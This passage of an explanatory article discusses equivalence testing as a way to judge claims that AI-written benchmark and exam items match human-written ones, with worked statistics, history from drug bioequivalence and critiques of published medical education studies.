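# Equivalence testing for claims that AI-written benchmark items match human-written items

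## AI-written items and the statistics used to compare them

An equivalence test is a statistical test of whether two things differ by less than an amount the investigator sets in advance. Drug regulators have used such tests for more than thirty years to decide whether a generic drug behaves in the body like the original. Language models now write many of the questions used to test students and other language models, and developers often describe these questions as comparable to ones written by human experts. An equivalence test is one way to check that claim.

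An item is one question or task in a test, together with its scoring key, which records what counts as a correct answer. A benchmark is a collection of items that researchers give to language models to compare them. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A test-taker is a student or language model that answers the items. An item pool is a set of items from one source, such as all the items that one model or one group of experts wrote for a given purpose.

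### How language models write items

The simplest method is for the developer to prompt a model with a description of the subject and format, perhaps a few human-written examples, and a request for a batch of questions with answers. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, observe that synthetic generation often yields unrealistic, redundant or out-of-scope examples. Developers therefore tend to add steps before and after the prompt.

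*YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source pipeline that writes questions from documents. The software splits each document into passages and summarizes it. Several language models then write questions from a passage and the summary, quoting the text in the passage that supports each answer. A string-matching program compares the quotations with the passage and discards questions whose quotations match poorly. The last step groups near-duplicates and keeps one question from each group. Twenty trained annotators judged about 2,000 of the questions, with three annotators per question, and found roughly 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source.

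Other pipelines keep more human labour. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on designing English lessons for language learners. The tasks went through design, drafting, expert review, revision and approval in batches of up to 144, and the experts' comments on one batch informed the next. "AI-written" therefore covers anything from items that no person has read to items that an expert has revised and approved, and findings about one kind are only weak evidence about the other.

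Whether generated items match human ones matters mostly because expert items are slow and expensive to produce. In the case Truong and colleagues studied, workshops with school social workers had produced 16 example prompts. The *YourBench* pipeline, by contrast, generated new versions of seven MMLU subject sections from a few Wikipedia pages each, for under $15 in total. If cheap items work as well as expert ones, a developer can replace a benchmark whenever it becomes too easy for models or its questions leak into training data. If they don't, people will draw conclusions about models or students from scores they misinterpret.

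The evidence behind claims of a match varies considerably. *SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on scanning probe microscopy, describes its automatically produced questions as being of "near-expert quality". Its evidence is that four language models gave 200 of the questions average scores between 3.86 and 4.71 out of 5, without comparing them with questions written by experts. *YourBench* did compare its generated questions with the originals, and eight language models finished in the same order on both sets, but the generated questions were harder. Whether that counts as a match depends on which property of the items is being compared.

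### Item analysis

Item analysis is the standard way to describe how an item performs once people or models have answered it. Suppose ten test-takers answer a four-option multiple-choice item whose correct answer is C, along with 20 other items.

| Test-taker | Score on the other 20 items | Option chosen | Score on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | C | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | C | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | C | 1 |
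| 4 | 14 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | C | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | C | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | A | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | C | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | A | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | A | 0 |

Difficulty is the proportion of test-takers who answer correctly, here 6 out of 10, or 0.6, so a higher value means an easier item. A developer cannot rely on a prompt to set difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had language models sort items from a large reading and writing test by difficulty. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached an agreement of 0.578 with the empirical levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All the models struggled with hard items, and the newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

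Discrimination is how well an item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. One common index, which Mondal, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *ItemSight*, include in their item-analysis software, is the proportion of the top 27% of scorers who answer the item correctly minus the proportion of the bottom 27% who do. With ten test-takers, each group has about three people. All of the top three and one of the bottom three answered correctly, so the index is 1.00 − 0.33 = 0.67. Benchmark researchers often prefer the correlation between the score on the item and the score on all the other items, which uses everybody's answers. In the table, this correlation is 0.58. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out that a hard item need not distinguish test-takers by proficiency. For example, an item that everyone gets wrong is as hard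 as possible but does not separate stronger from weaker test-takers.

Distractors are the wrong options in a multiple-choice item, and a good one attracts people who do not know the answer. By the usual rule a distractor functions if at least 5% of test-takers choose it. Option A drew three people here and B drew one, while nobody chose D, so two of the three distractors function. (With only ten test-takers a single choice is already 10%, so in practice the rule needs a larger group.)

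Key correctness is whether the recorded answer is right. It deserves particular attention in generated items because the model that writes the question usually writes the key too. If the key in the example had mistakenly been A, the same ten answers would give a difficulty of 0.3 and a correlation of −0.73. The item would look hard, and weaker test-takers would seem to do better on it than stronger ones.

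In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models, mostly lightweight ones of the 2025 generation, write 16,669 items in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They removed about 11% of the items as ambiguous, wrongly keyed or otherwise unusable. Among the six models that wrote items in every subject, the share of broken items ranged from 3.5% to 14.1%. The models with more broken items also tended to write less discriminating ones (a correlation of −0.62), which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that many generated sets look hard because they are faulty. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six models. One of them, gpt-5-mini, had the fewest broken items and the highest discrimination, and without it the correlation calculated from their published averages shrinks to about −0.15.

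Human-written items have faults too. *Quality of multiple-choice questions in medical internship qualification examination* analyzed 120 exam questions at an Ethiopian university and found a mean discrimination of only 0.08. Thirty-seven questions had negative discrimination, and barely half of the distractors functioned. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found poorly discriminating items in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, even though experts had reviewed them.

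All these figures depend on who took the test, since the same item would have a lower proportion correct in a weaker group. Item response theory is meant to separate the test-taker's ability from the item's parameters by modelling the probability of a correct answer as a function of both. In a common version, that probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is ability, a is the item's discrimination and b is its location on the ability scale. A higher b means a harder item.

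### Comparing two pools

In an invented example, a language model writes 50 items, a group of experts writes another 50, and the same large group of students answers all 100. The average difficulty is 0.66 in the AI-written pool and 0.62 in the human-written pool. Item difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.20 within each pool.

The effect size is the size of the difference. Here the raw difference is 0.04, meaning the AI-written items are easier by four percentage points. Researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation so that they can compare it across measures. The result is called Cohen's d, which here is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2.

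Another 50 items from each source would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary between such draws. For this design it is 0.20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.04, as large as the observed difference.

A significance test assesses whether the data justify rejecting a statement called the null hypothesis. In the ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero, meaning that all the items the model might have written and all those the experts might have written have the same average difficulty. The p-value, here 0.32, is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. A difference with a p-value above 0.05 is called non-significant, which means only that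 the data do not rule out a true difference of zero.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.12, so the data are consistent with the model's items being anywhere from four percentage points harder than the experts' items to twelve points easier. The 90% interval, which is used in equivalence tests, is narrower and runs from about −0.03 to 0.11.

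Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. For the ordinary test, the positive conclusion is that there is a difference. A study of this size would detect a true difference of 0.08 only about half the time, and a true difference of 0.04 about one time in six. With 200 items in each pool, the standard error would halve and the power to detect a difference of 0.08 would rise to about 98%.

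### Reversing the null hypothesis

The ordinary test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a difference, while an equivalence test puts it on whoever claims a match. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference the investigator will still call a match. The data must reject that hypothesis to support a claim of equivalence. The most common procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, the pools pass exactly when the 90% interval lies wholly inside the margins. If the investigator in the example had chosen a margin of 0.05 in either direction, the pools would fail because the interval from −0.03 to 0.11 extends above 0.05. Failing the test would not show that the pools differ.

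Equivalence testing grew out of drug regulation. Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, trace the public concern to reports of poisoning with digoxin, a heart drug, in the early 1970s. A British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally raised the amount of the drug that reached patients' blood from the same dose. Two products could therefore contain the same quantity of the same drug and still act differently, and regulators needed a rule for deciding when they acted alike.

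For some years the standard rule was what Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, called the power approach. An analyst declared two products equivalent if the ordinary test found no significant difference and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference large enough to matter. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that this rule can fail products because their difference was measured more precisely. In his example the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The products pass as equivalent with a standard error of 6 but fail with a standard error of 2. The two one-sided tests give sensible results in both cases. In 1992 the FDA adopted the corresponding interval rule, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio of average bioavailability (roughly,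 how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream and how fast) to lie between 80% and 125%.

Rogers, Howard and Vessey (1993) introduced equivalence testing to psychologists in *Using Significance Tests to Evaluate Equivalence Between Two Experimental Groups*, but few adopted it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, attributed this partly to a lack of accessible software and of guidance on setting margins, and supplied a spreadsheet, an R package and a practical primer. Psychologists have used the method more since then. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that equivalence tests remain underused in the life and natural sciences, where researchers still routinely report a non-significant result as "no difference".

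## Why a non-significant difference does not show a match

Researchers who report "no difference" after a non-significant test assume that the test would have detected a difference if the two pools differed. The conclusion that the pools match follows from that assumption, but the assumption is true only if the study was large enough to detect any difference worth caring about. Comparisons of test items seldom are.

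Take the earlier example, in which item difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.20 within each pool, and suppose the model's items are easier by 0.10, or ten percentage points. A comparison of 10 items from each source will still give a non-significant result about 80% of the time. With 50 items from each source, this falls to 30%, and with 200, to about 0.1%. If there were no true difference, the result would be non-significant 95% of the time, whatever the number of items. A non-significant result in the ten-item study is therefore almost as likely with a ten-point gap as with no gap, so it does little to distinguish the two cases.

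Treating a non-significant difference as a match gives developers who hope to report a match an incentive to run small, noisy studies, since these are the least likely to find a significant difference. Such a study would fail an equivalence test because its confidence interval would be too wide.

Medical statisticians have complained about the error for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. A sample size calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the investigators enrolled 100. With so few patients, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile was real, which is no higher than the test's false-positive rate when there is no difference. They concluded that the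 treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

The same misreading can hide a benefit. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. According to Altman and Bland, the non-significant results led to a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment's value.

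In *Claims of equivalence in medical research*, Greene, Concato and Feinstein (2000) examined 88 papers from 1992 to 1996 whose main claim was equivalence. In 67% of them, researchers declared equivalence after an ordinary test failed to find a difference. In another 10%, they made the claim without any statistical evaluation, and in only 23% did they set a boundary and test against it. A quarter of the studies had 20 patients or fewer per group. Only about half had set out to study equivalence, which suggests that some researchers turned to it when they did not find the difference they had hoped for.

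### A worked case from anaesthesiology

*Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written items in a regular 30-item exam taken by 157 students at a German medical school. Senior faculty wrote 15 of the items. The other 15 came from a GPT model that the researchers had adapted using lecture slides, past exam questions, national learning objectives and faculty publications. The underlying model is GPT-4 in the abstract but GPT-3.5-Turbo in the methods section, so it is unclear which model the claim is about. An educational specialist reviewed every item, and the students did not know that a model had written any of them.

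The analysis covered 14 faculty items and all 15 AI-written ones. Difficulty averaged 0.81 for the faculty items (standard deviation 0.19) and 0.79 for the AI-written items (standard deviation 0.18; p = 0.38). Hölzing and colleagues concluded that the model can write questions with properties "comparable to those written by experienced faculty".

They do not report an interval for the difference, but their means and standard deviations are enough to calculate one. The standard error is √(0.19²/14 + 0.18²/15) = 0.069. For a 90% interval with this many items, the margin of error is about 1.70 standard errors, or 0.12. The observed difference, AI minus faculty, is −0.02, so the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.10. The AI-written items could be up to 14 percentage points harder than the faculty items or up to 10 points easier. On a 30-item exam, an average student would get about four fewer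 answers right in the first case and three more in the second.

The calculation is rough because nine of the 14 faculty items had difficulties above 0.9, and values bunched near the maximum are not normally distributed. Still, a better method could not extract much more information from 29 items. A t-test on pools of this size would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than a third of the time. It would reach 80% power only if the true difference were about 0.20.

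The discrimination results are weaker still. The index, which again compares the top and bottom 27% of scorers, averaged 0.09 for the faculty items and 0.08 for the AI-written ones, with a p-value of 0.59. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.07 to 0.05, a width of 0.12, which is larger than either average. The data are therefore consistent with AI-written items that barely discriminate and with ones that discriminate about 50% better than the faculty items.

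Hölzing and colleagues excluded one faculty item after seeing the results because its discrimination was −0.22, which they attributed to an unclear key. Dropping such an item makes sense when grading students. It is harder to justify when comparing item writers, since the faculty did write the item, and three AI-written items with negative discrimination (the lowest was −0.07) stayed in. The exclusion favoured the faculty, but that one item out of 30 determines which pool has the higher average discrimination. With it put back, the faculty average falls from 0.09 to about 0.07, just below the AI average of 0.08.

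Hölzing and colleagues also sorted the items into categories such as "very simple" and "acceptable correlation", and wrote that these analyses "confirmed" the lack of significant differences. Further tests on the same 29 items cannot confirm much. They list the small number of items as a limitation and ask for larger studies. Their data suggest that the averages were close in this exam, but fall far short of showing that the model's items match the faculty's in general.

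### Other exam studies

Much of the recent work on AI-written exam questions uses the same reasoning. Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley (2025), in *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, gave medical students in St Andrews questions written by GPT-4 and by people. Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, tested students and doctors in Cologne on medical imaging. Law, So and colleagues (2025), in *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, compared questions for an emergency medicine entry exam in Hong Kong. Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, used neurophysiology questions in Bonn. Vogt, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Can students identify AI?*, compared AI-written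 questions with items from the German national licensing exam.

The table lists the non-significant comparisons from these studies. The intervals are approximate because they come from the published means and either the standard deviations or the p-values. Differences are AI minus human, so a positive difference in difficulty means the AI-written items were easier.

| Study | Items (AI / human) | Test-takers | Averages (AI v human) | p-value | 90% interval | Wording of the conclusion |
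|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 50 / 50 | 142 | Difficulty 0.70 v 0.64 | 0.176 | −0.01 to 0.13 | "do not perform any differently" |
| | | | Discrimination 0.24 v 0.28 | 0.175 | −0.09 to 0.01 | |
| Linde and colleagues | 24 / 24 | 128 | Difficulty 0.67 v 0.65 | 0.658 | −0.08 to 0.12 | "psychometric parity" |
| | | | Discrimination 0.29 v 0.27 | 0.673 | −0.04 to 0.08 | |
| Law and colleagues | 100 / 100 | 24 | Discrimination 0.22 v 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.02 | "non-inferiority" |
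| Laupichler and colleagues | 20 / 20 | 145 | Discrimination 0.29 v 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 to 0.07 | "comparable" |
| Vogt and colleagues | 30 / 30 | 119 | Difficulty 0.76 v 0.93 (medians) | 0.134 | Not calculable | "no differences were detected" |

(The Cologne and Bonn figures for discrimination are correlations between an item and the test score. The others are differences between top and bottom scorers.)

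Vogt and colleagues found that the typical AI-written item was 17 percentage points harder than the typical licensing item, but the difference was not significant because linked questions left only 39 units to compare. When they tested the two models separately, the items by Google's Gemini did differ significantly from the licensing items (p = 0.028). Law and colleagues, with 100 items in each pool, found a highly significant gap in difficulty of only nine points. Judging a match by significance would therefore mean treating the nine-point gap as a problem but not the 17-point gap.

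At St Andrews, the AI-written items were somewhat easier and somewhat less discriminating, and the intervals for these differences only just include zero. Ahmed and colleagues report that 24 of the 50 human-written items had a discrimination above 0.3, the level they say a graded exam would normally require, compared with 12 of the 50 AI-written items. An ordinary test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is some evidence against the conclusion that the questions do not perform any differently, but it should not be given much weight, because the counts were almost equal at a cut-off of 0.2 (33 and 32) and one can nearly always find some cut-off that separates two pools.

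A non-inferiority test is a one-sided equivalence test of whether the new items are worse by less than a margin set in advance. Law and colleagues use the term "non-inferiority" when discussing discrimination, but they set no margin. Their interval is consistent with the AI-written items being worse by 0.10, a large difference given that the human-written items averaged only 0.26.

Sometimes the hypothesis itself contains the fallacy. Linde and colleagues preregistered the prediction that there would be "no statistically significant difference" between the pools. This predicts the outcome of a test, and researchers can make that outcome more likely by testing fewer items. Preregistration and blinding guard against bias, as does the random assignment used in the AHEAD trial (*Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*), but they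 do not narrow the interval.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that tests written by GPT-4o "do not differ significantly" from tests built by human experts, and declared the hypothesis supported without testing any human-written items. They gave 22 GPT-4o items to 45 students, compared the averages with unspecified benchmarks from human-written tests, and left a direct comparison to future work. The analysis excluded five items because every student answered them the same way. Of the remaining 17, ten have negative discrimination in the results table. The text gives the average discrimination as 0.75, but the 17 values in the table average about −0.13.

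In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026) gave 159 Australian medical students 25 items by Microsoft Copilot and 25 by a paediatrician. Discrimination averaged 0.19 for the AI-written items and 0.29 for the human-written ones (p = 0.03). Difficulty differed by a non-significant 0.07 (p = 0.23), much like the 0.06 at St Andrews. Knight and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the human-written questions did better "across all quality indicators", and described the gap in difficulty as small to moderate. The St Andrews team took similar evidence on difficulty to show a match. The Australian figures give an interval from about −0.03 to 0.17 for the difference in difficulty, which supports neither conclusion.

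In *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions* (Klausner and Mark, 2026), pharmacy students did better on ChatGPT's questions than on the instructor's in one course and worse in the next, in both 2024 and 2025. Over the two courses combined, ChatGPT's questions were significantly harder. A study of only one course would have got the direction wrong for the other.

### When a trivial difference is significant

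Significance tests mislead in the other direction when the pools are large. Suppose each pool has 1,000 items, difficulty again has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the AI-written items are easier by 0.02. The standard error is 0.20 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) = 0.009, and the p-value is 0.025. The difference is significant, but it would give the average student only two more correct answers on a 100-item exam. The 90% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.035, which is within an equivalence margin of 0.05 in either direction, so the pools would pass the equivalence test.

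With 50 items per pool, the same difference of 0.02 would have a p-value of 0.62, and many researchers would report a match. The larger study gives much better evidence that the gap is small, but under a significance test, only its result counts against the model. This matters especially for benchmarks because a language model can easily write thousands of items.

In a small part of their study, Klausner and Mark asked 91 students to say whether each of 20 questions came from ChatGPT or the instructor. The students were right 53% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Here the researchers did use two one-sided tests, with limits of 40% and 60%, and concluded that the students' performance was equivalent to guessing. On the published figures, an ordinary test against 50% would have given a p-value of about 0.01. Both results can be right, because the students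 probably did a little better than chance, but by much less than the researchers' ten-point limit.

Linde and colleagues asked their test-takers a similar question and found that 49% of identifications were correct, which did not differ significantly from chance. They concluded that people could not recognize the AI-written items. The non-significant difference does not justify that conclusion, but an equivalence test with the limits that Klausner and Mark used would have supported it, because the 90% interval calculated from Linde and colleagues' figures runs from about 46% to 52% and falls within those limits.

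### Small effects and observed power

Authors sometimes point out that the difference was small as well as non-significant. *From Model to Classroom* (2025), a study of reading questions in Portuguese, reports that the human-written items were the most difficult and the most discriminating, "although by a small margin", and concludes that models such as GPT-4o write "generally comparable" questions.

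A small observed difference is only an estimate, and a claim of equivalence depends on how large the true difference could be. In the anaesthesiology exam, the observed difference in difficulty corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.1, which is tiny by convention. But the 90% interval extends to a d of about 0.7, close to the conventional value of 0.8 for a large difference.

Estimates from small pools can also change a lot between studies. The Bonn group had earlier compared neurophysiology questions from an older ChatGPT model with human-written ones. Klausner and Mark give the results as 69% correct on ChatGPT's questions and 62% on the instructors', a difference that was not significant. In the newer study by Laupichler and colleagues, the figures were 77% and 48%. Discrimination also changed, from a clear advantage for the human-written items to near equality. The newer study used a different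 model and a broader list of topics, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But a teacher who had taken the first study as proof that ChatGPT's questions match human-written ones in difficulty would have been badly wrong about the second set.

Another defence is that the study had enough power. Some statistical software reports what researchers call observed power, meaning the power a study would have if the true difference were exactly the one observed. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this number adds nothing, because the p-value already determines it. For a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, observed power is 1 − Φ(1.645 − z), where z is the observed test statistic and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When p is exactly 0.05, z is 1.645 and observed power is 50%. When p is higher, observed power is lower.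 A researcher can therefore never truthfully write that the result was non-significant despite high observed power. (Two-sided tests give very slightly more than 50% at p = 0.05, and test statistics with unusual distributions can break the rule.)

Low observed power is no more informative. For difficulty, it is about 27% for the St Andrews study and 7% for the Cologne study, and the Cologne figure is lower only because its p-value is higher. A comparison of 10,000 items per pool that found a difference of 0.001 would have observed power of about 6%, even though its 90% interval would run from −0.004 to 0.006 and it would be strong evidence of a match.

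Hoenig and Heisey also describe the "power approach paradox". Suppose two studies have the same number of items and observe the same non-significant difference, but the first has less noise. The first study then has more power, so on the power argument it gives stronger support for "no difference". But it also has the lower p-value, which is supposed to mean stronger evidence against "no difference", so the two interpretations contradict each other. Schuirmann's drug example, in which products failed because researchers had measured them more precisely, has the same problem.

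A power calculation is more defensible if it uses a difference chosen independently of the observed one, even when it is done after the data are in. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) rightly notes that the objections to observed power do not apply to every post-hoc calculation. Showing that a study had a 30% chance of detecting a ten-point gap is a useful criticism of its design, but power calculations are much less useful as support for a match. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, a sample has a mean of 2 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The result is not significant, and the test had 97% power to detect a true mean of 4, but the data do not rule out 4 because it lies inside the interval.

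Researchers can also calculate power for the wrong unit of analysis. Linde and colleagues calculated how many participants they needed for 95% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and they describe their power as adequate. But their main test compared 24 items with 24 items, which gives only about 40% power to detect a difference of that size.

Hoenig and Heisey recommend looking at the confidence interval instead, since it shows which differences the data do not rule out. When a paper gives a p-value but no interval, a reader can usually calculate the interval, at least roughly, from the averages, the standard deviations and the number of items.

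## Choosing what has to match, and against which human items

A confidence interval describes one difference, and the investigator has to choose which one. The claim that a model's items are as good as human-written ones is neither true nor false until the investigator specifies which property has to match, whether a difference matters in one direction or both, and which human-written items to compare against. Two researchers who choose differently can correctly reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

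### One exam, several answers

The emergency medicine exam that Law and colleagues studied in Hong Kong shows how much the answer to whether items match depends on which property is compared. Twenty-six experts wrote one set of 100 questions and ChatGPT-4o wrote another, both using the same sample questions and writing guide. Six specialists who had written none of the questions reviewed both sets, and the experts and ChatGPT revised their questions in response. Then 24 doctors answered both sets.

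| Property | AI-written | Human-written | 90% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difficulty | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Mean discrimination | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Items with factual errors | 6% | 4% | −3 to 7 points |
| Items with no correct answer, or several | 11% | 1% | 5 to 15 points |
| Items of unsuitable difficulty | 14% | 1% | 7 to 19 points |
| Items that require applying or analysing knowledge | 16% | 44% | −38 to −18 points |

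(Differences are AI minus human. The intervals come from the published figures, and those for percentages are rough because the counts are small.)

The two sets might seem similar on factual errors alone, although the interval allows for seven more faulty items per hundred. They clearly differ in difficulty. They differ most in the kind of thinking they require, which the reviewers classified with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from remembering facts to analysing and beyond. The prompt did not ask for higher-order questions, so this result may reflect the prompt more than the model.

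Broad categories can also hide differences. The reviewers counted similar numbers of item-writing flaws in the two sets, 37 in the AI-written set and 35 in the human-written set, but the types of flaw differed. Eleven of ChatGPT's flaws were questions with no correct answer or more than one, compared with one of the experts' (p ≈ 0.005), while the experts wrote 15 ambiguous question texts to ChatGPT's three. An exam board would probably worry most about the questions without exactly one correct answer.

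The rows of the table also describe different versions of the items, because the reviewers counted flaws before the revisions and the doctors answered the revised questions. The doctors took the AI-written set as a mock exam and the human-written set three weeks later as the real exam. By then they had probably studied more and had more reason to try hard. If so, the human-written items looked easier than they would have in a fair comparison, and the true gap in difficulty is larger than 0.09.

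### Non-inferiority or equivalence

For some properties, such as the rate of wrong answer keys or ambiguous questions, a difference does harm only if the AI-written items are worse. A non-inferiority test suits these properties. If δ is the AI-written error rate minus the human-written one and Δ is the margin, the null hypothesis is δ ≥ Δ, and the AI-written items pass at the 5% level when the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for δ is below Δ. An equivalence test would be wrong here because AI-written items could fail it by having too few errors.

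When scores have to stay comparable, the AI-written questions should be neither much easier nor much harder than the human-written ones. Suppose the pass mark in Hong Kong were fixed at 60. If the average gap applied to a candidate who would score 55 on the experts' questions, that candidate would score about 64 on ChatGPT's and pass. If ChatGPT's questions were harder instead, some candidates who deserved to pass would fail. The null hypothesis should therefore cover both directions: δ ≤ −Δ or δ ≥ Δ.

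The right choice can depend on how the items will be used. In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (2026), researchers in Singapore gave 73 doctors 30 questions that ChatGPT-5.1 had drafted and clinicians had edited, along with 30 that educators had written. The doctors averaged 19.1 on the AI-assisted questions and 21.1 on the educators'. The researchers were asking a one-sided question, whether the AI-assisted questions were too easy, and they were not. An exam board that wanted to swap one set for the other would be asking a two-sided question, whether the sets were comparable. The same result counts against that, because using the AI-assisted questions without adjusting the scores would have lowered the average doctor's score by two marks out of 30.

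Whether discrimination has to be equivalent or only non-inferior depends on how the test will be used. Higher discrimination is usually welcome in a new test, so non-inferiority is enough. If the test replaces an existing one, the developer needs equivalence, because more discriminating items would spread candidates' scores further apart and change who passes.

Investigators should decide which direction of difference would count as an improvement before they see the data. Otherwise they can present any shift in difficulty as an improvement by describing harder items as more rigorous or easier items as more accessible.

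### Averages, spreads and individuals

Even when two pools have exactly the same average difficulty, they can make very different tests. In an invented example, each pool has 50 items with a mean difficulty of 0.60. Half the human-written items have a difficulty of 0.55 and half 0.65, while half the AI-written items have a difficulty of 0.95 and half 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.05 in the first pool and 0.35 in the second. Suppose the test-takers fall into three equal groups with these average scores out of 50:

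| Pool | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| AI-written | 25 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

Almost everybody gets the very easy items right and most people get the very hard ones wrong, so the AI-written pool separates the strongest and weakest groups by only half as much as the human-written pool does. With a pass mark of 24, a typical member of the weakest group would fail one test and pass the other. An equivalence test on mean difficulty would not detect this problem. With 500 items of each kind and the same averages, the 90% interval for the difference in means would run from about −0.03 to 0.03, which is within a margin of 0.05, so the pools would pass.

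Drug regulators have faced a similar choice. In FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), the agency distinguished average, population and individual bioequivalence. Average bioequivalence compares only the mean response to the two products, as in the 80–125% rule. Population bioequivalence also takes account of how much the response varies. Its main criterion is

((μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_T² − σ_R²) / σ_R²,

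where μ_T and μ_R are the average responses to the new and the reference product on a logarithmic scale, and σ_T² and σ_R² are their total variances. The result is zero for identical products and must stay below a set limit. If one puts the difficulties of the two invented pools into the same formula, the averages cancel out but the result is 48, because the AI-written pool has 49 times the variance.

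The formula lets a smaller variance in the new product offset a difference in averages. That may be reasonable for a drug, but a narrower range of difficulty in test items does not make up for a shift in their average difficulty. A test developer should therefore check the mean and the spread separately, for example with one interval for the difference in means and another for the ratio of standard deviations.

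Individual bioequivalence adds a requirement about each person, because two products can have the same average and spread while some patients absorb more of one and others absorb more of the other. The FDA calculated that if these personal differences have a standard deviation of 0.1356 on the logarithmic scale, about 10% of people would have a ratio outside 80–125% even if the averages were identical. Similarly, one student may do better on AI-written items and another on human-written ones, perhaps because one has memorized facts and the other is good at applying them. For language models, the corresponding question is whether they rank in the same order on both sets of items, which needs its own analysis.

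Developers do not always need the strictest level. Senn (2001), in *Statistical issues in bioequivalance*, argued that individual bioequivalence served no regulatory purpose. A regulator has to ensure that a drug is suitable for patients starting it, which Senn, following Anderson and Hauck, calls prescribability. Regulators do not require other drugs to show switchability, meaning that a patient can change from one product to the other without noticing. AstraZeneca, for instance, registered its own version of the asthma drug formoterol using its own trials, presumably without showing that patients could switch from Novartis's version. Senn saw no reason to demand more of a generic product.

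According to the FDA's 2022 draft of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, the agency was not using the individual approach in regulation at the time and used the population approach mainly for certain laboratory studies. The final version replaced the 2001 guidance in May 2026 and added detail on the population method.

Senn also points out that a bioequivalence trial is a shortcut that spares a manufacturer a full development programme. A claim that AI-written items match human-written ones is a similar shortcut. A developer who tests a new set of items directly, for example by showing that its scores predict job performance, does not need to match any human-written pool. Switchability matters when the developer adds new items to an existing test and people will compare the scores with earlier ones.

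### What test theory demands of alternate forms

Testing organizations have long had to replace one version of a test, called a form, with another. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average a person would get over many hypothetical sittings. Two forms are parallel if every test-taker has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance. They are tau-equivalent if the true scores are the same, even if the error variances differ. They are essentially tau-equivalent if the true scores may also differ by a constant, as when one form is two marks harder for everyone.

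Tau-equivalent forms can still give test-takers a reason to prefer one over the other. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a candidate has a true score of 55 on both forms. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 on one form and 6 on the other, the candidate has about a 5% chance of passing the first and about a 20% chance of passing the second. The noisier form helps candidates whose true score is below the pass mark and hurts those whose true score is above it.

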